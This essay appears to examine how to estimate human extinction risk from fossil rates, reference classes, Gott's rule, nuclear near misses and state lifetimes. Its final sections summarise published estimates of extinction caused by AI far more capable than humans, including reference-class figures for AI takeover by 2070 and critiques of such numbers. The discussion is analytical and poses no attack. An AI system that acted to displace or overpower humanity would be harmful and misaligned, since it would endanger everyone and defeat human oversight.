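Philosophers often recommend the principle of total evidence, which requires an estimate to use all the relevant information we have. The principle works well for asteroids, because we can estimate the risk from surveys of their paths instead of the long-run frequency of impacts, and so don't have to decide which past centuries are comparable.

The principle is harder to apply when we have only a list of properties. *Law, Statistics, and the Reference Class Problem* (Cheng 2009) considers a woman who develops cancer after a chemical spill and has to prove that the spill doubled her risk. If we define her reference class by everything known about her, she is its only member, and there are no statistics to use.

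Roth and Tolbert retell a puzzle with the same structure. Of 1,000 people at a rodeo, only 10 paid to get in. The crowd includes ten former Boy Scouts, nine of whom paid, and three Canadians, two of whom paid. Alfred is the only person there who is both. The chance that he sneaked in is 99% if we class him as a spectator, 10% as a former Boy Scout and 33% as a Canadian. Reichenbach thought the only remedy in such cases was to collect data on people who belong to both classes. Franklin calls the problem of combining the figures unsolved, and warns that any combination is unreliable when they conflict.

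No data can exist on the overlap of all the reference classes humans belong to, because no other species combines our range, numbers, diet and way of life. Under the principle of total evidence, an estimate should take account of everything relevant we know, but the principle doesn't supply a number. In practice people start from a broad class and adjust by judgement. For example, someone might take the risk of 1 in 25,000 estimated from mammal fossils and halve it because, in their opinion, living on every continent makes humans that much safer.

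### Averaging and pooling

The simplest way to avoid choosing a reference class is to average the six risks in the table, which gives a mean of about 1 in 7,200. Gott's rule contributes 60% of that, and without it the mean falls to 1 in 15,000. The geometric mean, which gives equal weight to equal ratios, is 1 in 20,000. These averages count mammals three times and hominins once, only because I listed three mammal rates.

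A statistical model can do better by using the data to weight each class. If extinction rates among mammal families average 0.4 E/MSY, with four families in five between 0.17 and 0.67, a gamma distribution with α = 4 and β = 10 describes them. Using this distribution as a prior has the same effect as adding four extinctions in 10 million species-years to the data for a particular group. Hominins have 16 extinctions in 16.8 million species-years, so their pooled rate is (4 + 16)/(10 + 16.8) = 0.75 E/MSY.

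| Group | Extinctions | Million species-years | Its own rate | Pooled rate | Pooled risk per century |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hominins | 16 | 16.8 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 1 in 13,400 |
| *Homo* | 6 | 7.7 | 0.78 | 0.57 | 1 in 17,700 |
| *Homo* before 100,000 years ago | 2 | 7.3 | 0.27 | 0.35 | 1 in 28,800 |

Pooling moves every group's rate towards the mammal average, and it moves smaller groups further than larger ones that start equally far from it. After pooling, the rates differ by a factor of two instead of three and a half, so the choice of class matters less. Smits used a similar model for North American mammals.

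The result still depends on how much we think families differ. If we thought they differed more, we would use a smaller α, and the hominin fossils would count for more. The model also assumes that the human family comes from the same population as other mammal families, which is part of the question of which reference class humans belong to.

Cheng argues that choosing a reference class is the same problem as choosing a statistical model. A class that is too broad can miss a real pattern, like a straight line drawn through data on students' study hours and grades when the true relationship bends. A class that is too narrow treats accidents of a few cases as a pattern, like a wiggly curve that passes close to every point but predicts new students' grades badly. Cheng proposes comparing classes with statistical formulas that reward a close fit and penalise complexity. These formulas can't find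 the best possible class, but a court only needs to decide which side's class is better.

Franklin finds this workable but doubts its theoretical basis, and prefers methods that pick out the relevant properties. Either approach could be tested on extinct mammals, because we know what happened to them, but too much detail can make the forecasts worse. In *How predictable is extinction*, Smits and Finnegan (2019) forecast species survival over millions of years. Adding information about each species' past helped as much as letting the effects of traits change over time, but a model with both fit its data too closely and gave biased forecasts.

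Roth and Tolbert show why such testing works for many cases but not for a single one. For example, one model might predict extinction from body size and another from diet, and both might match the average extinction rates of large species, small species, specialists and generalists. Their predictions could still differ for large generalists. A researcher can then count how many of the large generalists in the fossil record died out. At least one model must be wrong about them, and correcting it brings the predictions closer together. After enough repetitions, there is no sizeable group of species for which the models fit the data equally well but make very different predictions.

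A study of large generalists would be worthwhile, since humans resemble that class most. However, two models can give similar estimates for nearly every mammal and still give different estimates for a single species. Insurers can tolerate errors about individual customers if the totals are right, but a forecast of human extinction concerns only one species.

### Choosing a class to suit a conclusion

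The cancer patient in Cheng's example wants the court to compare her with women under fifty who have no family history of the disease, whose low risk makes the spill look more dangerous. The defendant would rather discuss her smoking. A jury wouldn't take seriously a class of sushi-loving women with blue handbags and red cars, but lawyers don't need such a class when they can choose among several plausible ones.

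The same fossil dates can give extinction risks for humans that differ by a factor of 40, depending on which period is counted. Excluding the past 100,000 years, on the reasonable ground that our rivals are gone, gave *Homo* a risk of 1 in 36,500 per century. Someone who wanted a high estimate could count only those 100,000 years and argue, just as plausibly, that recent conditions are the most like ours. The genus then had four extinctions in 0.37 million species-years, which is 10.8 E/MSY, or 1 in 925 per century.

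Statistical formulas offer little protection against this. *Simplicity and the sub-family problem for model selection* argues that they can't correct for models that researchers designed after seeing the data, or for a long list of candidates that nobody had a good reason to consider. The usual remedy is to choose the class before looking at the results, but that is difficult here because anyone who knows enough to propose a sensible class has probably already seen the rates. A more practical safeguard is to publish the result for every plausible class, including those that weaken the author's case.

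### Whether "intelligent species" is a class

Gott defends the Copernican estimate by saying that we have "no actuarial data on other intelligent species". Sober asks why that matters, since we have information about the lifetimes of many other species. Both think data should override the estimate, so they disagree about whether a species has to be intelligent for its lifetime to be evidence about ours.

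Intelligence arguably puts humans in a different reference class from other mammals, because it affects how a species finds food, where it can live and what can kill it, including dangers of its own making. An intelligent species might therefore last much longer than an ordinary mammal, or much less long, so the average duration of fossil mammal species could be too low or too high an estimate for humans.

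By Franklin's definition, intelligence is relevant if intelligent species last longer or shorter, on average, than others. Nobody can measure that, because the class of intelligent species has only one member, which is not yet extinct. If intelligence were still a reason to discard the fossil data, any other unique human trait would be too. For example, humans are the only living species that cooks, and if extinct hominins don't count, there are no data on how long species that cook last.

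Extinct hominins probably belong in the reference class, at least in part. If intelligence means making tools, the class includes several species that have already died out, but if it means being able to calculate how long one's species will last, only *Homo sapiens* qualifies. A rough test of whether intelligence helps a species survive is to compare *Homo* with the earlier, smaller-brained hominins. The earlier hominins had ten extinctions in 9.1 million species-years, a rate of 1.1 per million species-years, against 0.78 for *Homo*. We would expect a lower rate for *Homo* if intelligence helped, but chance could easily produce a difference of this size.

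Anthropologists have similarly argued over whether general patterns apply to our lineage. Van Holstein and Foley describe one extreme, Milford Wolpoff's "single species hypothesis", which held that culture was the hominins' way of life and kept their populations from splitting into species the way other animals' populations do. At the other extreme, researchers expect hominins to follow the same rules as other species. Van Holstein and Foley's results support neither view completely. New hominin species appeared more slowly as the number of species grew, as in many vertebrates, but within *Homo* they appeared faster.

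Gott's own comparisons weaken the case for putting humans in a separate class. By his figures, *Homo erectus* lasted 1.6 million years, Neanderthals 300,000 and *Tyrannosaurus rex* 2.5 million. Gott says that if we remain on one planet, we face the same risks as other species and will probably last about as long. If so, the records of those species are evidence about our own risk, and they imply a much lower risk of extinction in the next century than Gott's rule does.

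A lack of data weakens Sober's position. For the Berlin Wall, Sober would look at barriers that governments build to divide people who share a culture, rather than at walls in general. This class is sensible because it reflects the wall's purpose, but Sober gives no figures for it. Sober also admits that there is little data on species that, like humans, have existed for only 200,000 years. This gap matters if young mammal species are as vulnerable to extinction as young sharks and rays.

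I think Sober's argument is stronger. Doubts about whether intelligence matters are a reason to allow for a true extinction rate well above or below the mammal estimate, but they don't justify starting from no knowledge at all, as Gott's rule does.

### What a doubtful base rate can still do

Natural extinction in the next hundred years is very unlikely whichever reference class we use, because every risk in the table is 1 in 2,000 per century or less. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues use other species only to check the upper limit estimated from our own survival. They claim that similar processes probably produced the mammal and hominin rates and ours, not that those rates predict ours. Rates far above the limit would have meant something was wrong with it, but all of them are below it.

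A doubtful base rate can also help show how much explanation a claim needs. Someone who puts the natural risk at 1% per century implies that humans are 20 times as vulnerable as Gott's rule suggests, 250 times as vulnerable as the average fossil mammal at the middle rate, and over 4,000 times as vulnerable as the DNA rate suggests. Whichever reference class is used, they need a specific reason why humans are so much more fragile.

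The class matters more for decisions about money. With eight billion people alive, a risk of 1 in 2,000 per century is equivalent to an average of four million deaths per century. At 1 in 25,000 the average is 320,000 deaths, and at 1 in 435,000 it is about 18,000. A programme that halved the natural risk could be good value at 1 in 2,000 and poor value at 1 in 435,000, even before counting future generations. It therefore makes sense to check whether the decision changes within the range of plausible classes, and to work on choosing between them only if it does.

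## Whether technology breaks the comparison with other species

None of the mammals or extinct hominins used to estimate the fossil rates had vaccines, granaries or nuclear weapons. Caves observes that optimism and alarm about humanity's future both come from advancing technology. Alarmed people fear that it will change the world faster than we can adapt, while optimists believe it can save us by letting us control our environment, leave the Earth or alter our genes. An essay in Scientific American suggests that human thought may have begun a new eon of the planet's history, which would have to last hundreds of millions of years to count as one. At the middle fossil rate for mammals, 0.4 extinctions per million species-years (E/MSY), the chance that a species lasts 100 million years is practically zero. Optimism on that scale therefore assumes that the fossil rates don't apply to us.

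The argument against applying them has three premises:

1. A base rate applies to a new case only if the causes that produced it still operate.
2. Technology has removed some causes of extinction and added others.
3. No species in the fossil record faced the added causes.

If all three are true, the record can put an upper limit on our natural risk but contains no evidence about the risks people have created. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues reach much the same conclusion and offer "no similar guarantee" for dangers our ancestors did not face.

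### Whether the causes must be the same

An insurer could not price today's policies from the death rates of 1900. Those rates were accurate, but they reflect a different mix of dangers, because medicine and clean water have since removed many of the causes of death behind them.

A base rate can still apply after the causes of extinction change. The fossil average of 0.4 E/MSY covers 66 million years in which climates, predators and competitors changed many times. Someone who thinks every species eventually meets a danger it can't cope with might apply that average to humans even if all the old causes had gone.

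The recent history of other mammals counts against this. Over the past 500 years they have died out at about 70 times the average rate in the fossil record, mostly because of people. That one new cause made the old rate useless for forecasting their extinctions. A base rate can therefore be used after the causes change only if there is some reason to think that the new mixture of causes is about as deadly as the old one.

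Technology could also raise extinction risk by far more than it could lower it. At the middle fossil rate, the natural risk is 1 in 25,000 per century, and technology cannot lower the total by more than that. If it removes nine-tenths of the natural risk and adds none of its own, the total falls to 1 in 250,000. If it removes nine-tenths but adds a new risk of 1 in 1,000 per century, the total is about 1 in 1,000, almost the same as if it had given no protection.

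### Causes that people have removed

Many past extinctions came from gradual environmental change, evolutionary arms races or competition with other local species, according to Snyder-Beattie and colleagues. These causes are most dangerous to a species that lives in one region or depends on a few foods. A drought that wipes out an animal confined to one valley cannot reach people on every continent.

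Klotz (2026) questions the survival value of intelligence in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* but accepts that humans owe their wide range to it. Clothing, shelter, farming and navigation let people settle in deserts, tundra and remote islands, and the human population grew from perhaps a few hundred thousand 70,000 years ago to more than eight billion. But a wide range does not protect a species forever. *Homo erectus* lived from Africa to Java and lasted about two million years before it died out.

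Stored food does more to prevent extinction than to reduce the number of deaths. A stock that would feed eight billion people for three months would feed 200 million for ten years, if it didn't spoil and they could reach it. A few well-supplied groups could therefore outlast harvest failures that killed most of humanity. Some animals also hoard food, but rarely enough for more than a season.

Technology may also let people prevent some disasters. In 2022 NASA changed the orbit of Dimorphos, an asteroid about 160 metres across, by crashing a spacecraft into it. An asteroid 5 km across has roughly 30,000 times the mass, so this doesn't show that we could deflect one large enough to threaten the species. Impacts of that size happen about once every 6 million years, so preventing all of them would lower the risk by at most 1 in 60,000 per century.

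### Causes that people have added

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues use the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 to show how large the added risk might be. President John F. Kennedy thought the chance of a nuclear war lay between one in three and one in two. They suppose that one nuclear war in 1,000 would cause human extinction through nuclear winter, the cold and darkness that would follow if smoke from burning cities blocked the sun. Taking the lower odds, the risk of extinction that year was

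1/3 × 1/1,000 = 1 in 3,000

An annual extinction risk of about 1 in 3,000 is nearly five times the highest upper limit on natural risk, 1 in 14,000 per year, and about 290 times the lowest, 1 in 870,000. Assuming a 50% chance of war, the estimated risk was 1 in 2,000.

This compares the worst year of the Cold War with a long-run average. If every other year since 1945 had carried no risk, the average over those 81 years would be 1 in 243,000 per year, below the limit of 1 in 14,000. The average is then about 1 in 2,400 per century, still ten times the risk from the middle fossil rate.

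The odds of nuclear war in 1962 also can't have been typical, because at a one-in-three chance every year, the chance of 81 years without a nuclear war would be less than one in a hundred trillion. Observer selection can't explain this record, because we are assuming that 999 in 1,000 nuclear wars would leave survivors.

The calculation depends most on the one-in-1,000 figure, which is an illustration and not an estimate from evidence. Spread over 81 years, the crisis would add about as much risk as the middle fossil rate if the true figure were one in 10,000, and about a hundred times as much if it were one in 100. The comparison therefore depends on how likely a nuclear war would be to kill the last survivors, which no one has observed.

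A natural pathogen that kills its hosts too quickly tends to stop spreading, so evolution usually limits the damage. Someone designing a pathogen could avoid that limit by, for example, combining a long infectious period with a high death rate. The experts at the 2008 Oxford conference thought extinction by an engineered pandemic was forty times as likely as by a natural one.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite a rough 1% chance of 20 degrees of warming, which would make most of the planet too hot for people. The figure comes from a 2009 paper by the economist Martin Weitzman. Climate scientists have since narrowed their estimates of how strongly the planet responds to carbon dioxide, so 1% is probably too high. Even 20 degrees of warming might leave habitable land near the poles, where some people could survive.

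The list of added causes is also incomplete. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues note that a century ago, extinction by nuclear weapons or climate change may have seemed extremely implausible. They mention biotechnology and artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities as broad as a human's) as possible sources of future risk. The limit based on our survival so far can't cover technologies that nobody has invented yet.

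### Hazards without precedent

The extinction risk from any hazard is the chance that the disaster happens multiplied by the chance that it then kills everyone. Fossils contain some evidence about which species survive darkness, cold and heat, but none about how often governments start nuclear wars.

The asteroid that struck 66 million years ago threw up material that blocked sunlight, as smoke would in a nuclear winter. Klotz reports that about 76% of species died out, and that the survivors tended to be small, to eat many kinds of food, and to burrow or live in water. Humans' large size would count against them, but they eat almost anything and can build shelters. Rapid warming also has a precedent, since many geologists link it to the extinction 252 million years ago, which killed about 81% of marine species and 70% of land vertebrate species. An engineered pathogen has the weakest precedent,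 because no earlier species faced a designed disease.

Klotz argues that general intelligence is the only survival strategy that threatens the species that has it. But other living things have also changed the whole planet. Cyanobacteria filled the air with oxygen, which was poisonous to many microbes of the time, but the cyanobacteria survived and are still abundant.

Technology may already have caused extinctions among our relatives. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues describe our lineage's likely displacement of other hominins as an early form of anthropogenic extinction risk. If Neanderthals died out because newcomers had better tools, they were endangered by another group's technology. No earlier species faced nuclear war or designed diseases, but some may have faced technological threats with similar effects.

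### When to start the clock

Methods based on humanity's own survival don't need a comparison with other species, but they need a starting date. Counting from the origin of *Homo sapiens* gives a record of 300,000 years, nearly all of it from before technology added new causes of extinction, while counting from 1945 gives only 81 years.

The upper limit on the hazard is the annual rate that would have given humanity a 1 in 10 chance of surviving so far. This rate is ln(10)/t, where t is the number of years survived. For the 81 years since 1945, it is 2.303/81 = 0.028, or about 1 in 35 per year. At a rate just below that, extinction within a century would be about 94% likely. Our survival since 1945 is therefore almost no reassurance about nuclear weapons, although it isn't evidence that the danger is anywhere near that high.

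Gott's rule gives an equally dramatic result for the nuclear age, which is 81 years old. The chance that it ends within another 100 years is 100/(81 + 100), or 55%. But it could end without human extinction. The Berlin Wall, Gott's first example, ended when people were allowed through it. Similarly, the nuclear age could end if governments gave up their nuclear weapons or replaced them with something else, or if industry collapsed and nobody could build them.

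| Clock starts with | Age in 2026 (years) | Upper limit on annual chance of ending | Gott's chance of ending within a century |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 20,000 |
| *Homo sapiens* | 300,000 | 1 in 130,000 | 1 in 3,000 |
| Civilisation | 10,000 | 1 in 4,300 | 1 in 101 |
| Nuclear weapons | 81 | 1 in 35 | 55% |
| Human spaceflight | 65 | 1 in 28 | 61% |

The rows describe different endings, so their numbers can differ without contradiction. If humanity has only a 1 in 3,000 chance of dying out in the next century, the chance that the nuclear age ends through human extinction in that period can't be higher. Anyone who accepts Gott's rule for both the species and the nuclear age must therefore also accept that, if the nuclear age ends in the next century, the chance that it ends through extinction is at most about 1 in 1,660.

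Choosing a starting date means deciding which conditions matter. Counting from the origin of *Homo sapiens* assumes that the past century is no more dangerous than earlier ones, while counting from 1945 discards good evidence about asteroids and volcanoes. It is better to use the long record for natural hazards and the short one for nuclear weapons, then add the two limits. The total is still about 1 in 35 per year, because the natural limit is negligible compared with the nuclear one.

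### Spaceflight as protection

Settling other planets would protect humanity from any disaster confined to the Earth. Gott estimates that even one colony might double our long-term chances of survival. A constant hazard gives about the same result over long periods. If a planet's population lasts 2 million years on average, its chance of surviving 10 million years is 0.67%, and the chance that at least one of two independent populations survives that long is 1.34%. However, a second population raises the average time to extinction only from 2 million years to 3 million, unless survivors on one planet can resettle the other.

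It is a strong assumption that the extinction risks on Earth and Mars are independent. An asteroid that hits Earth would not affect Mars, but a war between the planets could harm both, and spacecraft could carry a slow-acting disease from one to the other. A colony that needs supplies from Earth would also die out if people on Earth did, which is why Gott insists that the colony should support itself.

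Gott worries that human spaceflight may end before anyone builds such a colony. In 1993, when it was 32 years old, his rule gave it a 95% chance of lasting between 10 more months and 1,248 more years. In 2006, at 45 years old, it had a 50% chance of lasting at least another 45, so Gott proposed settling Mars within that time. Twenty years later, nobody has landed there. Spaceflight is now 65 years old, and the rule gives it a 25% chance of lasting at least another 200 years.

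The forecast has the same weakness as Gott's others, since it relies on spaceflight's age when budgets, launch costs and rivalry between governments are better evidence of its prospects. But the case for Gott's plan requires only a serious chance that the programme will end within decades, not exact odds. Governments have abandoned expensive projects before, and Gott gives the example of the Chinese voyages of exploration that reached Africa under the admiral Cheng Ho (Zheng He).

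Gott also estimates the chance that we will ever settle another planet. Everyone alive was born on the first planet to have people. Gott treats planets like the numbered trams in Jeffreys's problem and gets a 50% chance that people will be born on at least one more. But the tram formula is an approximation that works for large numbers. Because planets come in whole numbers, the same prior gives totals of one, two, three and more planets probabilities in the proportions 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on. The chance of more than one planet is then 39%, and neither figure takes into account any information about rockets, money or Mars.

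### Weaknesses that humans share with other species

Technology may make less difference than either optimists or pessimists think if humans still have the weaknesses that drive other species extinct. The palaeontologist Henry Gee, in *The Decline and Fall of the Human Empire* (2025), argues that humans are not exempt from extinction. He relies on 2017 research by a Helsinki group, which found that competition drives the rise of species, while the environment drives their decline after their peak. In Gee's view, our decline became certain between 50,000 and 25,000 years ago, when *Homo sapiens* became the only surviving human species.

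The Helsinki pattern describes what happens after a peak, but there is no evidence that humans peaked so long ago. Since then our range has grown to cover the planet and our numbers have risen more than a thousandfold. Gee sees this success as part of the danger, because we now threaten the ecosystem we depend on.

In *How Humanity Can Change Course From Inevitable Extinction*, Gee adds several weaknesses that humans already have. Population growth peaked at over 2% a year in the 1960s and is now below 1%. Gee expects the population to reach 10 or 11 billion in the 2060s and perhaps fall to 1 billion by 2300. Humans also have less genetic variation than a single troupe of chimpanzees, which Gee thinks makes us prone to disease. And humans occupy the whole Earth as a single patch of habitat, so they have no other patch to move to.

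Gee's earlier *Scientific American* essay, "Humans Are Doomed to Go Extinct," applies the idea of extinction debt to humans. A species has an extinction debt when past damage to its habitat has already made its extinction inevitable, even though it still seems to be thriving. Species that dominate a habitat are most at risk, and humans take between 25% and 40% of what the world's plants produce.

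Humans have had low genetic diversity for a long time, which weakens it as a reason to expect extinction soon. According to Gee's *The life and death of the human species*, our ancestors numbered only about 1,000 breeding individuals between 900,000 and 800,000 years ago. Their descendants have had low diversity ever since, so our survival record already reflects whatever danger it brings. Crowded cities and air travel are new, so we can't use that record to estimate how dangerous low diversity is in combination with them.

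Gee's date for human extinction is harder to defend than the list of weaknesses. Gee told RNZ (2021), New Zealand's public broadcaster, that extinction might come within hundreds or thousands of years. The 2025 book says within the next 10,000 years, "with suitable hand-waving". Open Forum's *End of the species* (2025), a favourable review, says that Gee calculates the timing with Gott's method. But for a species 300,000 years old, Gott's rule gives only a 3.2% chance of extinction within 10,000 years, and the lower end of its 95% interval is about 7,700 years from now. Gee's date must therefore rest on the other evidence.

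Supporting that date would take a lot of evidence. To make extinction within 10,000 years 95% likely, the annual hazard would have to be about 1 in 3,300, or 300 E/MSY, which is 750 times the middle fossil rate for mammals. The weaknesses Gee describes would have to make humans that much more prone to extinction than the average mammal, despite our numbers and range.

### Falling birth rates

Falling birth rates are the most measurable part of Gee's case. Swanson and Tayman (2025), in *Human Extinction*, agree with Gee that low fertility will lead to extinction but expect it much sooner, in 2394. They found that the ratio of children under five to adults aged 15 to 44 fell by 7.5% between 2019 and 2024, and assumed that it would fall by another 7.5% every five years while death rates at each age stayed the same. Under these assumptions, world population drops from 8.1 billion in 2024 to 2.8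 billion in 2124, 363 million in 2174 and 1,694 people in 2324.

The result follows almost entirely from the assumption, because a ratio that keeps shrinking by a fixed percentage approaches zero. The projection must therefore end in extinction whatever the starting population. The rate of decline comes from a single five-year interval, which included the Covid-19 pandemic. Swanson and Tayman note that the projection does not account for uncertainty.

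A worldwide average also hides differences between groups. Suppose one community of a million people kept having three surviving children per couple. It would grow by half each generation and number about 130 million after twelve generations, or roughly 360 years. For low fertility to cause extinction, birth rates would have to stay below replacement in every community for centuries.

Fossil species did not deliberately limit the size of their families, so this part of Gee's case concerns a new cause of extinction. It is also the slowest of the new causes. A population can shrink for generations while people try to reverse the trend, whereas an engineered pandemic might leave only months to respond.

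### Gee's critics and the case for colonies

Gee proposes space colonies as the way to avoid extinction. theartsdesk's *Henry Gee* objects that humans are the first species known to understand that species go extinct, and that this should improve our chances of avoiding it. The reviewer also finds it odd that Gee ignores the many other technologies that might appear in the next few hundred years. But knowing about a danger helps only if people can act on it together, and nuclear weapons still exist after 81 years although people know what they can do.

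Gee thinks colonies must be established within 200 years, because a population of one billion or less could not sustain the technology. theartsdesk replies that a world of less than a billion people produced Galileo, Newton and Darwin. Darwin is a poor example, since the population had passed a billion by then. Galileo and Newton do show that a small population can make discoveries, but that is easier than maintaining the industries a colony would need.

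Publishers Weekly's review of Gee's *The Decline and Fall of the Human Empire* finds it contradictory that Gee warns that small, isolated populations are vulnerable to disease and inbreeding, then recommends founding such populations in space. Gee's answer is that each colony should have at least 1,000 people and occasional contact with the others. Gott's Mars colony would start with only eight people, plus frozen eggs and sperm for genetic variety. Even if every colony were fragile, having several would help as long as they failed at different times and the surviving colonies could resettle the failed ones.

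### Whether intelligence shortens a species' life

Gee treats humans as an ordinary species that has become too successful. Klotz asks whether the trait behind that success is a liability and, if so, whether creating artificial general intelligence would pass it on.

Klotz begins with groups that lack general intelligence but have lasted far longer than humans. Horseshoe crabs go back 450 million years and cyanobacteria at least 2.7 billion, compared with 300,000 years for *Homo sapiens*. But horseshoe crabs are a group of many species, most of them extinct, and comparing a group with a single species exaggerates the difference. Our own line of descent is as old as theirs. Klotz acknowledges a survivorship bias, since many other groups without intelligence died out and we notice the ones that survived.

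Evidence on brain size is more direct. Klotz cites a 2016 study in which mammals with larger brains were at greater risk of extinction because they have longer pregnancies, wean their young later and have smaller litters. Birds with larger brains have lower death rates. A large brain could therefore help individuals while making the species more vulnerable. However, the mammal study covers living species, whose greatest threat is human activity, so its result may mainly reflect how badly slow breeders cope with humans. Humans also breed slowly, yet they have become one of the most numerous large animals on Earth.

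Klotz finds no sign that intelligence helped species survive mass extinctions. Palaeontologists who study the mass extinction 66 million years ago list body size, diet and habitat among the traits that affected survival, but not brain size. Mammal brains grew larger afterwards, as the survivors spread into new habitats. No species in those extinctions could have stored grain or tracked an asteroid, so the events don't test whether intelligence like ours would help. Klotz accepts that this objection is fair but replies that no intelligent species has yet shown that it can prevent its own extinction.

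Klotz's strongest point is that humans took about 290,000 years to develop agriculture but only another 10,000 to develop nuclear weapons. If intelligent species create dangers faster than they learn to control them, intelligence could shorten a species' life even though it removes natural risks. The lack of detected signals from elsewhere in the galaxy might also suggest that technological species don't last, though Klotz calls this speculative. Humans are the only known example of a species going from agriculture to nuclear weapons, and nobody knows whether the time they took is typical.

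Humanity's age, about 300,000 years, is not enough to determine whether intelligence lengthens or shortens a species' life. At the middle fossil extinction rate for mammals, 89% of species reach that age. That share would be 70% if intelligence tripled the extinction rate and 96% if it cut the rate to a third.

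## Substitutes for the fossil record in published risk estimates

The fossil record has no examples of nuclear wars, engineered diseases or advanced AI, so people who estimate those risks look for evidence elsewhere. Some use how long states have lasted, how often nuclear powers have come close to war, or how many animal species died out after humans arrived. Others split a catastrophe into steps and estimate the chance of each.

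### How long states last

*On the Life Cycle of Empires* (Ciliberti, 2025) analysed 168 empires from the past five thousand years. They lasted 298 years on average, and half lasted more than 210. The ratio of median to mean is almost exactly what a constant hazard predicts. At a hazard of 1 in 298 per year, an empire has a 28% chance of ending within a century, compared with 0.004% for a mammal species at the middle fossil rate.

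In a study of 324 pre-modern states, the risk that a state would end rose steeply over its first two centuries and then levelled off, according to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023). A second database of 291 societies gave the same result, according to Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024). Neither study found that states become safer as they age, which Gott's rule implies they should.

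The rise in risk may come from gaps in the record. Wand (2024), in *A Bayesian Approach to Survivorship Bias in Historical Data Analysis*, points out that a state that fell within a few years may have left nothing for archaeologists to find, or historians may class it as an uprising. Wand's model, in which the risk is constant but longer-lived states are more likely to enter the database, fitted the 324 states practically as well as a rising risk did, and the second database slightly less well. Palaeontologists face the same problem with short-lived species that leave no fossils.

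Deciding when a state ended is also difficult. Kemp, who compiled the dates for the 324 states, explains in *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* (2024) that an end can be a full collapse, a change of political form such as Rome's from republic to empire, or a coup that replaced one Chinese dynasty with another. Ciliberti counts Rome and Byzantium as one empire but every Chinese dynasty separately. Kemp leaves out Elam and Venice, two of the longest-lived empires on Ciliberti's list, because their statehood or dates were too doubtful.

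Most of these endings killed only a small part of the population, and none killed everyone. State lifetimes therefore provide almost no evidence about extinction risk. They are more relevant to the risk of unrecoverable collapse, although most of the evidence is of recovery. The Pueblo societies of the American Southwest went through crises around AD 700, 890, 1145 and 1285, in which population fell and violence rose. People recovered each time, though more slowly than before.

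### Near misses and smaller disasters

Nuclear powers have never fought a nuclear war with each other, but they have had false alarms. In 1979 a training exercise on American warning computers looked like a Soviet missile attack. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that a satellite warning of American missiles was false.

To estimate extinction risk from such incidents, we need their frequency, the chance that one leads to war, and the chance that the war kills everyone. Counting incidents gives only the frequency. Suppose there have been ten serious incidents in the 81 years since 1945. If each had a 1 in 5 chance of starting a war, the chance of getting through all ten was about 1 in 10. If we take 1 in 5 as the upper limit for each incident, the risk of war is at most about 1 in 40 per year. If historians found 100 incidents instead, the limit for each would fall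 to 1 in 44, and the annual limit would be 1 in 36. A longer list of near misses therefore barely changes the annual limit, which stays close to the 1 in 35 calculated from the 81 years alone.

Learning more requires judging how close each incident came to war, and the same facts can support opposite judgements. Petrov's decision could be evidence that peace depended on one man's good sense, or that human checks on the machines worked.

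Researchers also disagree about the last step. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites one team of modellers that estimates a war between Russia and the United States could kill over 5 billion people, mostly through famine, and another that expects much less soot and milder effects. Even under the first team's estimate, about 3 billion people would survive.

Extrapolating from past disasters gives a number more directly. Steinhardt found in *Base Rates for Catastrophe* that among events that killed at least 1% of humanity, those ten times as deadly were about ten times as rare. Events that kill 10% happen about once in 500 years, so if the pattern held, an event that kills everyone would happen about once in 5,000 years. That is 2% per century, or 500 times the middle fossil rate. But the deadliest event on Steinhardt's list, the Black Death, killed 27%, and the data don't show that the pattern continues beyond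 that. There are good reasons to think deadlier events are rarer than the pattern predicts, because survivors would be scattered and an epidemic would run out of people to infect.

The blogger titotal argues in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that too few people have died because of AI to draw such a line, and that a line drawn now would describe today's systems, not the future ones people worry about.

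### Species displaced by a more capable one

Steinhardt also collected figures on the mammals that died out between 50,000 and 10,000 years ago, as humans spread. Of 493 species heavier than 10 kg, 168 (34%) went extinct. At one extinction per million species-years, we would expect only 4% to go extinct in that time. Steinhardt calls the 34% a share of all mammals, but most mammals are smaller and went extinct at a much lower rate.

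The losses were 5% in sub-Saharan Africa, where animals had evolved alongside humans, 66% in North America, and 67% in Australia and the neighbouring islands. Among species of 50 to 150 kg, the range that includes most adult humans, 36% disappeared. Following a review, Steinhardt attributes most of the losses outside Eurasia to humans, with climate change contributing.

In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff uses such losses as one of several reference classes for the risk that AI far more capable than humans would cause our extinction. The table gives the weighted average for each class over fifty years.

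| Reference class | Chance of extinction, or its nearest equivalent |
|---|---|
| Species that die out because a more capable one arrives | 6.7% |
| Earlier inventions that seemed threatening | 3.9% |
| Consumer products with a serious defect | 2.3% |
| AI systems so far | 0.07% |
| Known extinction threats, such as asteroids and bioweapons | 0.005% |

Freitas-Groff combines the reference classes in different ways and gets extinction risks by 2070 ranging from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. The figure for inventions depends on how many we count, since none has caused extinction. Freitas-Groff's starting assumption gives a risk of 0.5/(n + 1) after n inventions without an extinction, which is 6% for seven inventions and 0.6% for 81.

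Freitas-Groff observes that the more weight we give to what humans did to other animals, the more worried about AI we should be. But the 168 mammal extinctions are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because a single species, *Homo sapiens*, caused most of them. We can't infer from one capable newcomer how destructive such newcomers usually are. If our ancestors also displaced the Neanderthals, that adds another victim of the same newcomer.

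Steinhardt notes that new predators don't always cause extinctions, and that humans did partly because they hunted efficiently, lived almost anywhere and could eat other things when prey ran out. Anyone who uses this class for AI has to argue that AI would have similar advantages and compete with us for what we need. The class also gives no estimate of how likely anyone is to build such a system.

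### Breaking a catastrophe into steps

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give asteroid impacts as an example of a risk with a good causal model, in which measurements support each step. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. Physicists use data from nuclear tests to help calculate how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin farming worldwide.

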